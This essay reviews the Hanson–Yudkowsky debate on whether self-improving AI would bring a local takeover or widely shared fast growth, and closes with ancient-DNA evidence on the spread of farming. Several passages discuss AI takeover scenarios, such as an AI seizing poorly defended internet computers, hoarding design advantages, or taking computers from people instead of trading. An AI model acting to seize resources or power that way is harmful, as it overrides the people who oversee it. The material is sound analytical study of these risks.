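Hanson was more confident about the causes of the later growth modes. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to help grow crops. He thought it more plausible that farming had led to writing, and that people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson again credited networks of specialists, which only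 a large and dense economy could support.

Hanson warned from this that an AI might have full access to its own code and still lack the wisdom to make useful changes. This point does not depend on any growth rate. It is the most damaging one in his reply, because an optimizer gains little from access to the meta level if it cannot tell a good change from a bad one. Yudkowsky's threshold allows for such machines, but he had not shown that the threshold would be easy to reach, or that an AI past it would keep finding large improvements.

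Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into the theory. He had not even considered farming when thinking of major innovations. He now suggested that farming mattered because it produced many more people, though perhaps slightly worse thinkers because they ate badly. In his account, surplus crops then supported governments and cities, and people in cities invented writing. Like Hanson, he put farming before writing.

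Hanson asked in reply why anyone should expect a future change to the meta level to cause a speedup if past speedups had no particular connection with such changes. Yudkowsky did not answer this question in June.

### Whether population and output measure optimization

Yudkowsky replied in two parts on 21 November. The first, "Observing Optimization", objected to Hanson's measure of growth. Yudkowsky wanted to measure how fast good designs accumulate, and population size is a poor guide to that. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. It will replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the land can feed about 9% fewer wolves. The population falls even though evolution has produced a better design. Better weapons may also have reduced human populations in this way.

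Even biologists had trouble going from a theory of optimization to something visible in fossils. Yudkowsky cited George Williams's 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, which questioned the usual measures of evolutionary progress. The liver fluke is supposedly simple, but it passes through a series of different bodies in water, snails and sheep, and nobody can say how "advanced" that makes it. Yudkowsky expected sex to have made new adaptations spread faster, but he could not say whether it should have led to more species or fewer.

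Hanson hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect his ideas to, because otherwise Hanson could not see how to be confident in them. Yudkowsky replied that it depended on what the ideas were used for. He said that predicting an exponential with a particular doubling time requires a close fit to history, but asking only whether growth would stay within the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff requires much less.

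The point about precision is fair, but it leaves the theory without a test of its own. The wolf example also supports Yudkowsky's objection less well for the recent past, because Hanson's forecast is about world product, which includes income as well as population. An economy that doubled every month would be extraordinary whatever happened to the quality of designs.

In "Life's Story Continues", Yudkowsky broke the speed of optimization into three parts:

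- how many good improvements lie close to the current design
- how many resources go into the search
- how efficiently the optimizer turns those resources into results

An object-level innovation can affect any later search by opening up new possibilities or supporting a larger population. A larger population speeds up some searches more than others. Yudkowsky guessed that, under certain conditions, evolution speeds up with the logarithm of population, so growth from one million animals to 100 million would make it only a third faster. In Kremer's model of human history, a hundredfold increase in people makes technology improve a hundred times as fast.

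This was also his answer to Hanson's question. Changes to the meta level are rare, so ordinary innovations, some of them huge, account for most of the record. But the rarity of meta-level changes does not show that they are weak. Evolution cannot select a trait for speeding up evolution a thousand generations later, since any new trait has to give an advantage almost at once. Societies neglect such improvements too, because the benefits come late and go to everybody. Yudkowsky argued that if history looks like this without recursion, adding recursion should make progress much faster.

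Hanson partly agreed, writing that meta-level innovations might well be larger than average, but that an innovation's force also depended on much else, including how much new ground it opened up. Yudkowsky extended the history to human brains in a later post, but he had already avoided Hanson's test by giving up the prediction that the biggest speedups should follow changes to the meta level. The remaining theory is compatible with nearly any sequence of growth rates, so the historical record now provides little evidence for or against it. Yudkowsky also had trouble applying his own categories, remarking that his abstractions were "already breaking down" when he tried to decide whether DNA was a meta-level change.

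### How to choose what AI resembles

The argument about history reflected a disagreement over method. In "The Weak Inside View", on 18 November, Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems into three kinds. In the first, such as plotting the path of a moon rocket, engineers can calculate the result from the parts. In the second, a project resembles many earlier ones, and it is safer to ask how those turned out. In the third, the underlying causes change, so people cannot agree on which earlier cases are similar, and the best they can do is reason loosely about the causes. Yudkowsky put self-improving AI in the third group and claimed only that growth would be faster.

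Hanson was much less committed to his growth curve than Yudkowsky was to his argument about causes. Hanson put the chance that his series would break at between a quarter and a half. In June, a reader had asked Yudkowsky what it would mean if an AI built without safeguards did no major harm and Hanson's doubling time turned out to be right. Yudkowsky answered that "it simply means I'm stupid".

Hanson's reply, "Abstraction, Not Analogy", appeared the next day. He rejected the contrast between surface comparisons and deep causes, arguing that every comparison ignores some details and that whether this matters depends on the purpose. For example, someone who wants to know how hard a hammer hits should look at its length and the mass of its head, but someone who wants to decorate a wall with it should look at its texture and colour. He thought the first humans, farming and industry were similar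 in the ways relevant to understanding growth.

Yudkowsky objected that these examples involve examining the hammer itself rather than predicting its behaviour by grouping it with other things. In his own example, one person predicts that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, while another predicts it from how the poison affects the junctions between nerves and muscles. The second person could make the prediction even if nobody had drunk hemlock before. He wrote that calling human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" came very close to settling the argument by choice of words.

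Hanson answered that his grouping was not arbitrary, because growth economists had spent decades testing their concepts on systems like the one Yudkowsky described. In that system, capacity depends on knowledge, and stronger feedback suddenly speeds up growth.

This is a good reason to take growth economics seriously, but it supports only part of Hanson's case. Economists had tested ideas about innovation, investment and the spread of knowledge, but not the series of growth modes, which Hanson put together himself from a handful of transitions. His forecast that the economy will double every week to month comes from that series, so the wider literature gives it little support.

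### The Lucas critique

The 2013 report supported Yudkowsky's objection with a precedent from economics. After the Second World War, economists observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation known as the Phillips curve. Governments seemed able to choose between the two. But economists had observed this relation while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed let prices rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation and adjusted to it. The curve shifted, and by the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

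In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that an observed regularity may hold only as long as the behaviour behind it stays the same. To predict a new policy's effects, economists should therefore model the people who respond to it, including their preferences, technology and resource limits. Economists call this foundation for a large-scale model its microfoundations. Yudkowsky argued that growth curves need microfoundations too, because human minds produced the curves and growth could stop following them if those minds changed.

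He also gave a physical example of why knowing the causes matters. When Enrico Fermi's team tested the first nuclear reactor in 1942, they pulled out a control rod in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then announced that the next step would make the count keep climbing, because he had calculated that each fission would lead to slightly more than one further fission. Someone extrapolating from the graph would have expected the count to level off again. It doubled every two minutes until Fermi stopped the reaction. Each neutron was producing 1.0006 others on average, and a small share of those arrived late. Without that delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

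Yudkowsky used the reactor to ask whether each unit of improvement in an AI would lead to less than one further unit, slightly more than one, or many more, not to claim that minds behave like uranium. He attributed the middle answer to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. Fermi could predict the break because he understood neutrons, but nobody, including Yudkowsky, had comparable knowledge of how intelligence responds to investment.

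The Lucas critique has the same limitation. It gives a reason to distrust an old curve, but no reason to expect the new one to be higher or lower. Yudkowsky argued separately that it would be higher. Hanson's models let the economy add workers by copying emulations, but Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger or better designed minds would be worth more than additional ones, just as no number of chimpanzees can replace a scientist. Leaving out these improvements would make Hanson's growth rates too low.

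After reading a draft, Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible, and that every useful model leaves out important things. Yudkowsky agreed but thought that all the omitted factors would make growth faster. The ones he listed would, but bottlenecks would slow it, because fast thinkers still have to wait for slow experiments and people may remain necessary for some tasks. Economists have since built the kind of causal models Yudkowsky asked for, and their results range from explosive growth within a few years to hardly any visible change before 2040.

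Yudkowsky also objected that people who use the outside view choose different comparisons. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, and Kurzweil compared it with Moore's law. A commenter on an internet forum classed AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of zero. The outside view works well for predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping, because this year's shopping is much like last year's. With AI, the prediction depends on which comparison is used, and the method provides no way to choose one.

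For the same reason, Yudkowsky thought Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time was too precise. The criticism is sound, because two or three past speedups could not support so narrow a range even if the causes of growth stayed the same, and a change in those causes makes the range even harder to defend. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated causal models are also hard to fit to limited data and leave plenty of room for error. His objection widens the range of plausible growth rates in both directions, although he expected the true rate to be higher.

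### Fast growth and local growth

None of this shows that a single project would account for the growth. Yudkowsky acknowledged the gap in his first post, where he wrote that a self-improving AI need not cooperate with a large society of equals but called that "a separate topic". Removing the protected level could speed up thousands of machines that sell improvements to one another just as well as it could speed up a single machine.

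In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky described two extremes. In one, a few secretive projects build AIs so different that they cannot use each other's improvements, and the first to pass the threshold leaves the rest behind. In the other, many similar AIs each gain more by selling a discovery than by hiding it, so most of the improvement in any one AI comes from the others. Total AI capability could grow equally fast in both cases.

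Speed matters if the leader can keep its improvements to itself. Suppose it is seven days ahead and everyone follows the same exponential path. If ability doubles every month, the leader is about 17% ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is twice as capable as its rivals. If it doubles every 2.8 hours, the rate Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky's scenario, seven days allow sixty doublings, and the leader is about a billion billion times as capable. But if rivals can copy each improvement within hours, they are never seven days behind, and the gap stays small at the two slower rates.

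Yudkowsky thought that high enough returns would be sufficient for a local takeover. If some trick led to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, rivals would be unlikely to find it in those five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it. He said that even he found this example too extreme to be plausible. For less extreme cases, he partly accepted Hanson's argument that successful AI designs would become more alike and therefore easier to share. Chess programs had improved faster once their developers began to publish the code. Yudkowsky now found a world of many competing AIs "not completely unthinkable", though he still expected one of them to pull ahead.

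## Why Hanson expected the gains to spread, and the cases of life and human brains

Hanson's case against a local takeover depends on his claim that early adopters gained less with each transition. He described the historical record in *History of Transition Inequality*. The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he gave three possible reasons for the decline.

In the earliest case, many-celled life, Hanson thought that a probably tiny lineage soon came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth, if not its mass. He did not know how large the first group with human brains was, but our ancestors had since gone through periods when at most a few thousand people gave rise to everyone now alive, and later waves of migrants from Africa had almost completely displaced earlier ones. The first farmers did less well, because many of the people around them learned to farm. The first industrial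 countries gained even less, at least when Hanson counted descendants instead of income.

Some of this evidence is weak. Hanson also mentioned that groups of about seventy people had apparently colonized Polynesia and the New World. Those founders had so many descendants because they reached uninhabited land, so we can learn little from their success about outgrowing rivals. One reader of *History of Transition Inequality* replied that many-celled organisms dominate only the tiny fraction of life that people find interesting to look at. Another thought inequality should be measured in power, not offspring.

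### Generations, shared information and interdependence

Hanson's first reason for expecting the gains to spread was that the economy now doubles in fewer generations. If a generation lasts 25 years, his doubling times are about 9,000 generations for hunting, 36 for farming and less than one for industry. If families who adopted the new way of life grew by 1% more per generation than everyone else for one doubling time, then among hunters they would replace everyone else. Among farmers, they would become 43% more numerous relative to the rest, and in an industrial economy, less than 1% more numerous.

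His second reason was better sharing of information. When lineages cannot learn from each other, a better way of living spreads only if the people who have it replace the people who don't. Once others can copy it, the original group displaces fewer of them.

The third was that groups which depend on each other are harder to displace. Hanson thought the industrial revolution had happened to Western Europe as a whole. Britain started it but gained little on its neighbours, while Western Europe gained more on the rest of the world. As trade connects larger areas, a small group should find it harder to leave everyone else behind.

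Hanson considered the trends in sharing and interdependence fairly robust, but admitted that the first reason was sensitive to changes in generation times. Machine intelligence could change generation times enormously. If copying a machine worker takes an hour, a one-month doubling time contains about 700 generations, roughly twenty times as many as a doubling in the farming era. The first reason would then imply more inequality than in the farming transition. Hanson's conclusion that the future would hold "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world" therefore depends on the trends in sharing and interdependence.

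### How long a head start lasts

In explaining the first reason, Hanson supposed that the time before others find similar innovations is a fixed fraction of the doubling time. If the leader's head start lasts L and its output doubles every D, then before anyone follows, its output is multiplied by

2^(L/D)

If the lag L is always half the doubling time D, the leader grows by 41% before others follow, whether the economy doubles every 900 years, every 15 years or every month. A fixed fraction would therefore make the leader's gain in output the same at every transition. It can explain why first movers gained less in descendants, since each doubling contained fewer generations, but not why they would gain less in wealth. Their gain in wealth would shrink only if sharing and interdependence made L a smaller fraction of D.

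The assumption becomes much more important as growth speeds up. If the head start stays the same in months, the leader's growth during it changes like this:

| Head start | Output doubles every 15 years | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.004 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| 4 months | 1.02 times | 16 times | 170,000 times |
| 1 year | 1.05 times | about 4,000 times | over 4 quadrillion times |

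The bottom right figure is physically absurd, but the one beside it is enough for a takeover. If world product is $50 trillion a year, a firm that starts at $12 billion a year and doubles its output every month could, after a year, produce about as much as the world did when the doublings began.

If output doubled every month instead of every 15 years, rivals would have to copy the leader's methods 180 times faster to keep the leader's gain as small. A method that once took ten years to copy would have to be copied in about three weeks. If output doubled every week, copying would have to be 780 times faster, and the same method would have to be copied in less than five days.

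Some kinds of imitation could speed up that much. Copying a program takes minutes once someone has the file. Rivals with their own machine researchers could study the leader's products at machine speed. They could also start early, because a technology this valuable would attract attention long before it worked well. James Miller, a guest contributor to the debate, made this point about brain emulations in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted. He imagined a group with $300 million renting about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, just to show that an emulation was possible. The first emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Everyone would then expect cheaper and faster versions, and Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions building them.

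If so, the leader would have many well-funded rivals close behind. This did not reassure Miller, because he expected the American and Chinese militaries to take large safety risks to win. Hanson answered that there need not be a race to win.

Other kinds of imitation would stay slow. Rivals might need permits, court rulings or new factories, which would not come sooner just because the leader's machines think faster. More basically, the followers have not yet adopted the new growth mode, so their human engineers still think at human speed as they try to understand a machine that designs better machines. The leader's growth speeds them up only if the leader sells them its tools or its machines' work. Hanson's fixed fraction is therefore plausible if the leader trades with everyone else, but hard to defend otherwise.

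### What widens or narrows a lead

Hanson returned to the subject on 16 November in "Friendliness Factors", also in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone and asked what determines how far the best product leads the rest. He listed fifteen factors but did not estimate how strong any was.

Several of Hanson's points develop the reasons he gave in June. If firms need parts from each other, the winner's suppliers share its gains. If competitors can find out what others are doing, they copy the best design, and common standards help them use what they learn. Firms that own large shares in each other care less about who wins and can afford to be more open. Hanson thought farming and industry had been so much less winner-take-all than the origin of life mainly because information leaked more easily, and he saw this as a good sign for the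 future.

Other factors increase the lead. Winning one round may make it easier to win the next. A resource may take little effort to seize and defend compared with what it is worth. Quality may also depend on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, so whoever gets those right is far ahead. Hanson called this "lumpy" design.

Yudkowsky objected to the title, since he used "unfriendly" to describe an AI's goals and behaviour, not how far ahead it was. After Hanson reworded the post, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own. He argued that competitors with very different designs should differ more in performance, and that an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. He put most weight on "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement.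 Hanson was not sure he understood this and saw no reason why AIs should build on earlier wins any more than human teams of toolmakers do.

Two people could thus accept the same list and still disagree about a takeover, since the outcome depends on which factors are strongest.

### Engelbart and the cost of working alone

Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart's team of toolmakers as an example of a group that gained little from a head start. Engelbart described his plan in the 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, and the system he demonstrated in 1968 already had linked documents, email and video conferencing. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never claimed his team might take over the world. But he thought that anyone who feared a takeover by a small group with a lead in self-improving tools should, by the same logic, have feared Engelbart's team.

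Hanson doubted that the result would have been very different even if Engelbart had travelled through time and seen modern software. He thought the team would still have lacked the thousands of small insights that come from a large community of users, which means tool design isn't lumpy in the terms of his list.

In the head-start formula, Engelbart's team had a very long L because it could foresee where computing was going, but it never had a short D because it grew no faster than the rest of the industry. The example is good evidence that foresight alone does not produce a takeover, but it is not evidence about what happens to a group that starts growing faster than everyone else. It is also a single case. If plans like his succeeded one time in ten, the first attempt would still have a 90% chance of failing, so his failure gives little support to a probability below 1%.

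The stronger part of Hanson's argument is that secrecy slows the leader. Suppose an economy of firms sharing the new technology would double every month, while a project working alone doubles every three months because it has to find all the small insights itself. In a year's head start, the project then grows 16-fold, instead of the roughly 4,000-fold it would have grown at the sharing economy's rate. Once others adopt and share the technology, they grow eightfold every three months while the project only doubles, so they close the 16-fold gap in six months.

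How much a project loses by working alone therefore matters as much as how long it stays ahead. Human toolmakers lose a lot because one team has limited people and knowledge. Hanson had evidence about human teams but not about an AI that could run thousands of copies of itself, which might have much of the community it needs inside the project.

### The first replicator

Yudkowsky asked Hanson what distinguished Engelbart's case from the two times a world takeover had succeeded, the origin of life and the appearance of the human brain. He said he did not mean farming or industry. He thought the move to self-improving AI, in which the optimizer itself would change, was comparable to the origin of life, at least in size.

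In *The First World Takeover*, posted on 19 November 2008, Yudkowsky described an early universe in which nothing built on past success. A star that burned longer or brighter did not pass those traits on to later stars. This changed with the first replicator, which may have been a single molecule or a ring of chemical reactions that produced more of itself.

Yudkowsky argued that the first replicator mattered because it changed how good designs were found, not because of how many copies it made. If the odds against finding such a pattern by chance were 10^30 to one, ten billion copies would improve them to 10^20 to one, and the copies together would still weigh far less than any mountain. But some copies contained errors, and a few of those copies replicated better. These variants became more common and produced further variants, so for the first time the search for good designs started from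 the best ones found so far. He wrote that if someone had swapped several tons of early replicators for a few dozen modern cells, life would have jumped ahead by billions of years, even though its total mass would have shrunk.

The other molecules could not share in the first replicator's success. Yudkowsky pointed out that it had nothing to trade improvements with. Everyone now alive is descended from that replicator, not from the mountains and hills.

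Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in this account, though he thought it more likely than not that life had started before the Earth existed. He could accept the account and keep his position because the first replicator had no rivals. Firms, governments and other AI projects would surround an AI project from the beginning, so it would have to outgrow rivals that were searching for better designs only a little more slowly. The origin of life shows how much something tiny can grow without competition, but not how long a leader can stay ahead of competitors.

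The first replicator also didn't take over the world as a single agent. Yudkowsky noted that evolution took over, while the original pattern has few copies left. The replicator's descendants have competed with and eaten each other ever since. One AI project might likewise produce millions of rival lineages. That could be just as bad for humanity, but it wouldn't be the kind of takeover Hanson's argument is about, in which a single project or machine overpowers the others.

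One reader of *The First World Takeover* noted that the origin of life was inconceivable from anything that had happened before, whereas Hanson's models already predict an abrupt change, most likely through brain emulations. Hanson is therefore not in the position of an observer who had seen only stars before life began. Another reader objected to one of Yudkowsky's examples of a modern organism that might be put into the ancient world, a roundworm. The worm lives on rotting vegetation, which would not exist there, so it would soon die. This minor objection supports Hanson's point about interdependence, because an advanced design may be useless without the other things it depends on.

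### Human brains and the species boundary

The human brain is a better comparison, since other animals already had brains when humans appeared. Yudkowsky discussed it on 23 November in *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution but have never seen intelligence. The Believer predicts that brains will someday design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years, though they may take a billion years to get that good. This greatly underestimates what human brains can do, but the Skeptic finds it ridiculous, because animal brains have produced nothing of the kind in hundreds of millions of years, while evolution can make a living cell.

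The Skeptic then asks why only humans should take off. Chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans, the Skeptic argues, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Even if chimpanzees were worse at everything, both species would still gain from trade, by David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage.

To illustrate the law, suppose an AI can design 100 chips or write 100 reports in a day, and a person can design one chip or write 10 reports. The AI is better at both, but if the person writes 10 reports that the AI needs, the AI saves enough time to design 10 more chips. It can give the person five of those chips and keep five, which leaves the person with five chips instead of the one they could have designed that day.

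The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's help would be worth. In the example, the AI gains nothing if describing and checking the reports takes more than a tenth of its day. One reader of *Surprised by Brains* added that Ricardo's law leaves out theft. People usually gain little by killing each other for property, because a person's skills are often the most valuable thing they have, and those skills die with them. An AI might care more about computers, which it could seize undamaged. If the person's computer would let the AI design 50 more chips a day, a trade worth five chips a day would not protect the person.

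Yudkowsky did not claim to know why chimpanzees had failed to keep up. The Believer only lists possibilities, such as small advantages that compound as a young brain learns. The next day, in another post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he guessed that understanding other minds might have led to better self-understanding, then to language and politics, and that politics would have rewarded still cleverer brains. On this account, evolution could produce what looked like a sudden jump while continuing at a constant pace. He admitted that nobody could speak with authority about the order of events.

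He was also modest about the comparison, explaining in the comments that its main purpose was to show how surprising intelligence would once have seemed, so that people would not reject self-improving AI just because it sounded absurd. The comparison supports taking a takeover seriously but does not show that one is likely.

Hanson replied in the comments that the chimpanzees lost because useful genetic information hardly ever crosses the boundary between species. Once early humans had the key changes in their brains, those changes could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation. Differences of language and culture slowed this sharing, but enough information got through to limit what the first people with an innovation could gain. He said the key question was what barriers would prevent this sharing from continuing.

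Yudkowsky thought the answer was "entirely obvious". He expected the gains to come from rewriting the software of minds and, to a lesser extent, from better hardware. Even if many AIs traded such improvements, which he thought unlikely, a person could not install a better algorithm in a human brain. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky still had to explain why the improvements would not spread from one AI to the others.

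Yudkowsky had explained why people could not use the improvements themselves, which was enough to make AI dangerous to people. Hanson was asking whether rival AIs could use the improvements, which matters more to whether a single project would take over. If rival AIs could use them but people could not, one could expect a world of competing AIs, where people would depend on owning some of the AIs or on having something to sell.

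### Whether the four events belong in one group

Yudkowsky complained in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, a post of 20 November, that calling all these events "singularities" nearly settles the argument. He wanted to know whether Hanson had grouped them because they look alike or because he had reasoned about how they work. He used the example of fitting a hammer into a toolkit. Hanson had said that the hammer's volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry around. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who pictures packing the kit will see that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is still awkward to pack.

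Hanson had said he thought of the earlier transitions as sudden increases in growth. When Yudkowsky asked whether he really wanted to rely on that, Hanson defended grouping the transitions this way by appealing to growth economics.

For this step of the argument, how easily an innovation can pass to others matters more than how suddenly growth sped up, although sudden growth is a sensible basis for comparing growth rates. Hanson's explanation sorts the four events in *History of Transition Inequality* into two pairs. The first owners of many-celled bodies and human brains, which spread through genes, won almost everything, while the first users of farming and industry, which spread through ideas, had to share the gains. The first adopters' share may therefore have dropped once, between the second event and the third, instead of declining steadily across all four.

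The evidence cannot distinguish these possibilities. If the first movers' gains were unrelated to time, the four events would have one chance in 24 of falling in exactly descending order. If the only real difference is between genes and ideas, the chance is one in four, because only the order within each pair is random. That is likely enough to make the descending order poor evidence of a continuing trend.

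This weakens the outside view more than it weakens Hanson's explanation. A steady trend would let us expect the next transition to be more equal than the last without knowing anything about AI. But if there was only a single change, from genes to ideas, the next transition will be fairly equal only if AI improvements also pass easily between competitors. To find out whether they do, we have to look at how AI projects work, which is the inside view Hanson had hoped to avoid.

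### Whether an AI project would leak like a factory

Software is easier to copy than a factory in that a stolen program works as well as the original, even if the thief does not understand it. But a reader of *Outside View of Singularity* pointed out that farming and industrial methods were hard to keep secret because others could usually figure out how they worked. A company that keeps its AI on its own servers reveals only what the AI produces, so its software is harder to copy.

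That also means a project could trade without giving away its design. Yudkowsky noted that many information companies keep their source code private and sell products or services. Customers would benefit, and some of the gains would spread, but rivals would not necessarily catch up. Selling services would also reduce the disadvantage of secrecy, since the project could buy whatever it did not make.

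Carl Shulman, another guest contributor, argued that the first project able to make cheap brain emulations would have a reason to keep the design private. It could use the emulations as researchers while its rivals still had to hire people, so it would get far more progress per dollar spent on research. If it sold the design, it would probably lose control of it, and competition would drive down the profits.

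Hanson replied that Shulman and Yudkowsky were overlooking the opportunity cost. A project that uses its own emulations gives up the rent others would pay for them, so each one effectively costs the project its market price, even if it cost little to make. If buying from oneself at cost were a great advantage, firms would combine into huge cooperatives, but conglomerates tend to be inefficient. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could raise all the money it needed. Shulman answered that lenders would have to believe they could enforce repayment, which they might not be able to do if the borrower became powerful enough.

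Hanson was right about how to count the cost, but this does not establish that the project would rent out its emulations. If an emulation rents for $100 a day and a day of its research is worth $50 to the project, the project should rent it out. If the research is worth $300, because it improves a design that nobody else has, the project should keep the emulation. The decision depends on how much the research is worth, which was already in dispute.

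Knowledge also leaks from factories when workers change jobs. A project staffed by emulations or other AIs might not have this problem. In Hanson's own scenario, competition keeps most emulations near subsistence, and those who can no longer pay for their hardware face eviction, which means death. Shulman argued that if millions of copies of one person would accept this peacefully, someone must have very reliable control over them, and that the same control would let a project use its emulations to take over the world. The project could presumably also rely on them to keep a secret.

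Hanson doubted that early emulations would be so cooperative. He noted that twins fight and that people who share an ideology split into factions, and he thought it would take some time to learn how to modify human nature substantially. Emulations of ordinary people might therefore leak information much as ordinary employees do. His reply applies less well to AI that programmers write directly, which Yudkowsky expected to arrive first, because such AI would not start out with human loyalties and quarrels.

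## Who gained from the farming and industrial transitions

Hanson thought the first farmers had displaced fewer people than earlier winners did, because many of their neighbours learned to farm. When he wrote this in 2008, nobody had enough ancient DNA to check it. Geneticists now have genomes from well over a thousand prehistoric people in Europe and western Asia, which show that very few of the neighbours learned to farm across most of Europe.

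### Farmers and foragers in Europe

Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, sequenced 317 ancient genomes and analysed them with published ones, for a total of more than 1,600. They found a sharp boundary from the Black Sea to the Baltic. People of Anatolian descent brought farming to the area west of it and largely replaced the local foragers, starting in the Balkans about 8,700 years ago and reaching Denmark about 5,900 years ago. Foragers east of the boundary kept their territory and way of life for thousands of years longer.

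| Region | Forager ancestry after farming reached western Europe |
|---|---|
| Britain | apparently none from local foragers |
| Most regions west of the boundary | rarely above 10% |
| Denmark | up to about 25%, mostly from foragers elsewhere |
| Portugal, earliest farmers | 27–43% |
| East Baltic, Ukraine, western Russia | nearly all, until about 5,000 years ago |

Other samples give a wider range. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene*, which covers 657 people from 16 regions, puts the farmers' contribution at between 40% and 98%. An older simulation, *Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA*, gives a much lower figure. In it, farmers from Anatolia and the Near East contribute only 25% of central European ancestry, because they absorb so many foragers on the way. The foragers who already lived in central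 Europe still contribute less than 9%, so they lost out by either estimate.

Radiocarbon dates from early farming sites show that farming crossed Europe at about one kilometre a year. At that speed it takes 3,000 years to cover 3,000 kilometres, long enough for Hanson's farming economy to double more than three times. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, asked how much copying happened during that time. They simulated farmers and foragers who moved, had children, competed for food and sometimes learned from each other, then looked for the learning rate that best reproduced the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans.

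The best estimate is that only about one farmer in a thousand at the edge of the farmed area converted a forager each year. Intermarriage could have had the same effect as learning, but it must also have been rare. Even if no forager ever learned from a farmer, both partners must have come from the same group in more than 98% of couples.

The result is very sensitive to how often people copied their neighbours. In a simplified version of the simulation, learning rates above 0.3% a year left the original farmers with less than half the ancestry across most of the landscape. At rates above 1% a year, almost none of their ancestry reached the far end. Farming spread at nearly the same speed in all these cases.

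This supports Hanson's view that early adopters gain less when knowledge spreads easily. But he also believed that knowledge already spread fairly easily by the time of farming, which evidently was not true in most of Europe.

The farmers may not have driven the foragers out. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, fitted a different simulation to genomes from 67 people along the Danube route. They estimated that farmers had about five times the foragers' effective population (a measure based on genetic diversity, not a head count) and that the two groups competed directly only to a limited extent. Mixing increased for roughly 70 generations after farmers arrived in an area, though the data are consistent with anything from 2 to 136. The sharing Hanson had in mind did happen, but by then the farmers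 greatly outnumbered the foragers.

### Places where foragers took up farming

*Lasting Lower Rhine–Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (2026) reports that a population with about 50% forager ancestry lasted 3,000 years longer in the rivers and wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse than in most of Europe. Among the region's earliest Neolithic people, the study found a mother and daughter with only forager ancestors, and others whose forager share ranged from 37% to 84%. In the Baltic, the Neolithic transition was gradual and brought little or no farmer ancestry, according to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*.

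Farming seems to have spread in North Africa through both migration and local adoption. Migrants from Europe seem to have introduced it to the north-west about 7,400 years ago, and *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* suggests that local groups then adopted it rapidly. Further east, Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025) report in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb* that the local foragers' ancestry largely persisted.

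Central Anatolia is the most important case for Hanson's argument. People in the Fertile Crescent began farming between 10,000 and 9,000 BC, and farming reached central Anatolia around 8300 BC. *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* compares a forager who lived there 15,000 years ago with later farmers and finds 80–90% genetic continuity. Local foragers had mostly taken up farming themselves, several centuries or more after people in the Fertile Crescent had started.

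These were close relatives of the people whose descendants populated Europe. The biggest winners in Europe were therefore early followers rather than the first farmers. Tsoupas and colleagues note that the early farmers of Iran were genetically distinct from the farmers who spread into Europe, so the Iranian farmers had little part in this expansion. Anatolians had a location advantage because they could expand into land that only foragers occupied.

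The farming transition brought enormous gains to farmers as a group, at least in Europe, but the gains to the communities that farmed first are much less obvious. People also took up farming independently at least seven times, from Mexico to China, so no single founding group was in a position to take over the world. These independent origins fit Hanson's argument better than the European replacement figures do.

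### More descendants but worse food

Counting descendants is a strange way to measure gain here, because the first farmers seem to have eaten worse than foragers. *From Foraging to Farming* (Weisdorf, 2003) cites skeletal evidence that the last foragers in some regions were healthier than the farmers who followed them. Farming was also hard work. Its surplus eventually supported craftsmen, priests and chiefs, but this did little for the people who grew the grain.

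Rowthorn and Seabright (2010), in *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition*, explain why people might have taken up farming anyway. Foragers could melt into the forest when attacked, but farmers had to defend houses, fields and stores, and the weapons and walls they acquired made them a threat to their neighbours. Some invented numbers show how this could trap everyone:

| | Food left for our group if the neighbours forage | If the neighbours farm |
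|---|---|---|
| Our group forages | 10 | 6, after raids |
| Our group farms | 12 | 8, after paying for defence |

A group does better by farming whatever its neighbours do. It gets 12 instead of 10 if they don't farm, and 8 instead of 6 if they do. But once both groups farm, each has 8 instead of the 10 it started with. A new way of life can therefore spread rapidly, and its adopters can multiply, without making them better off.

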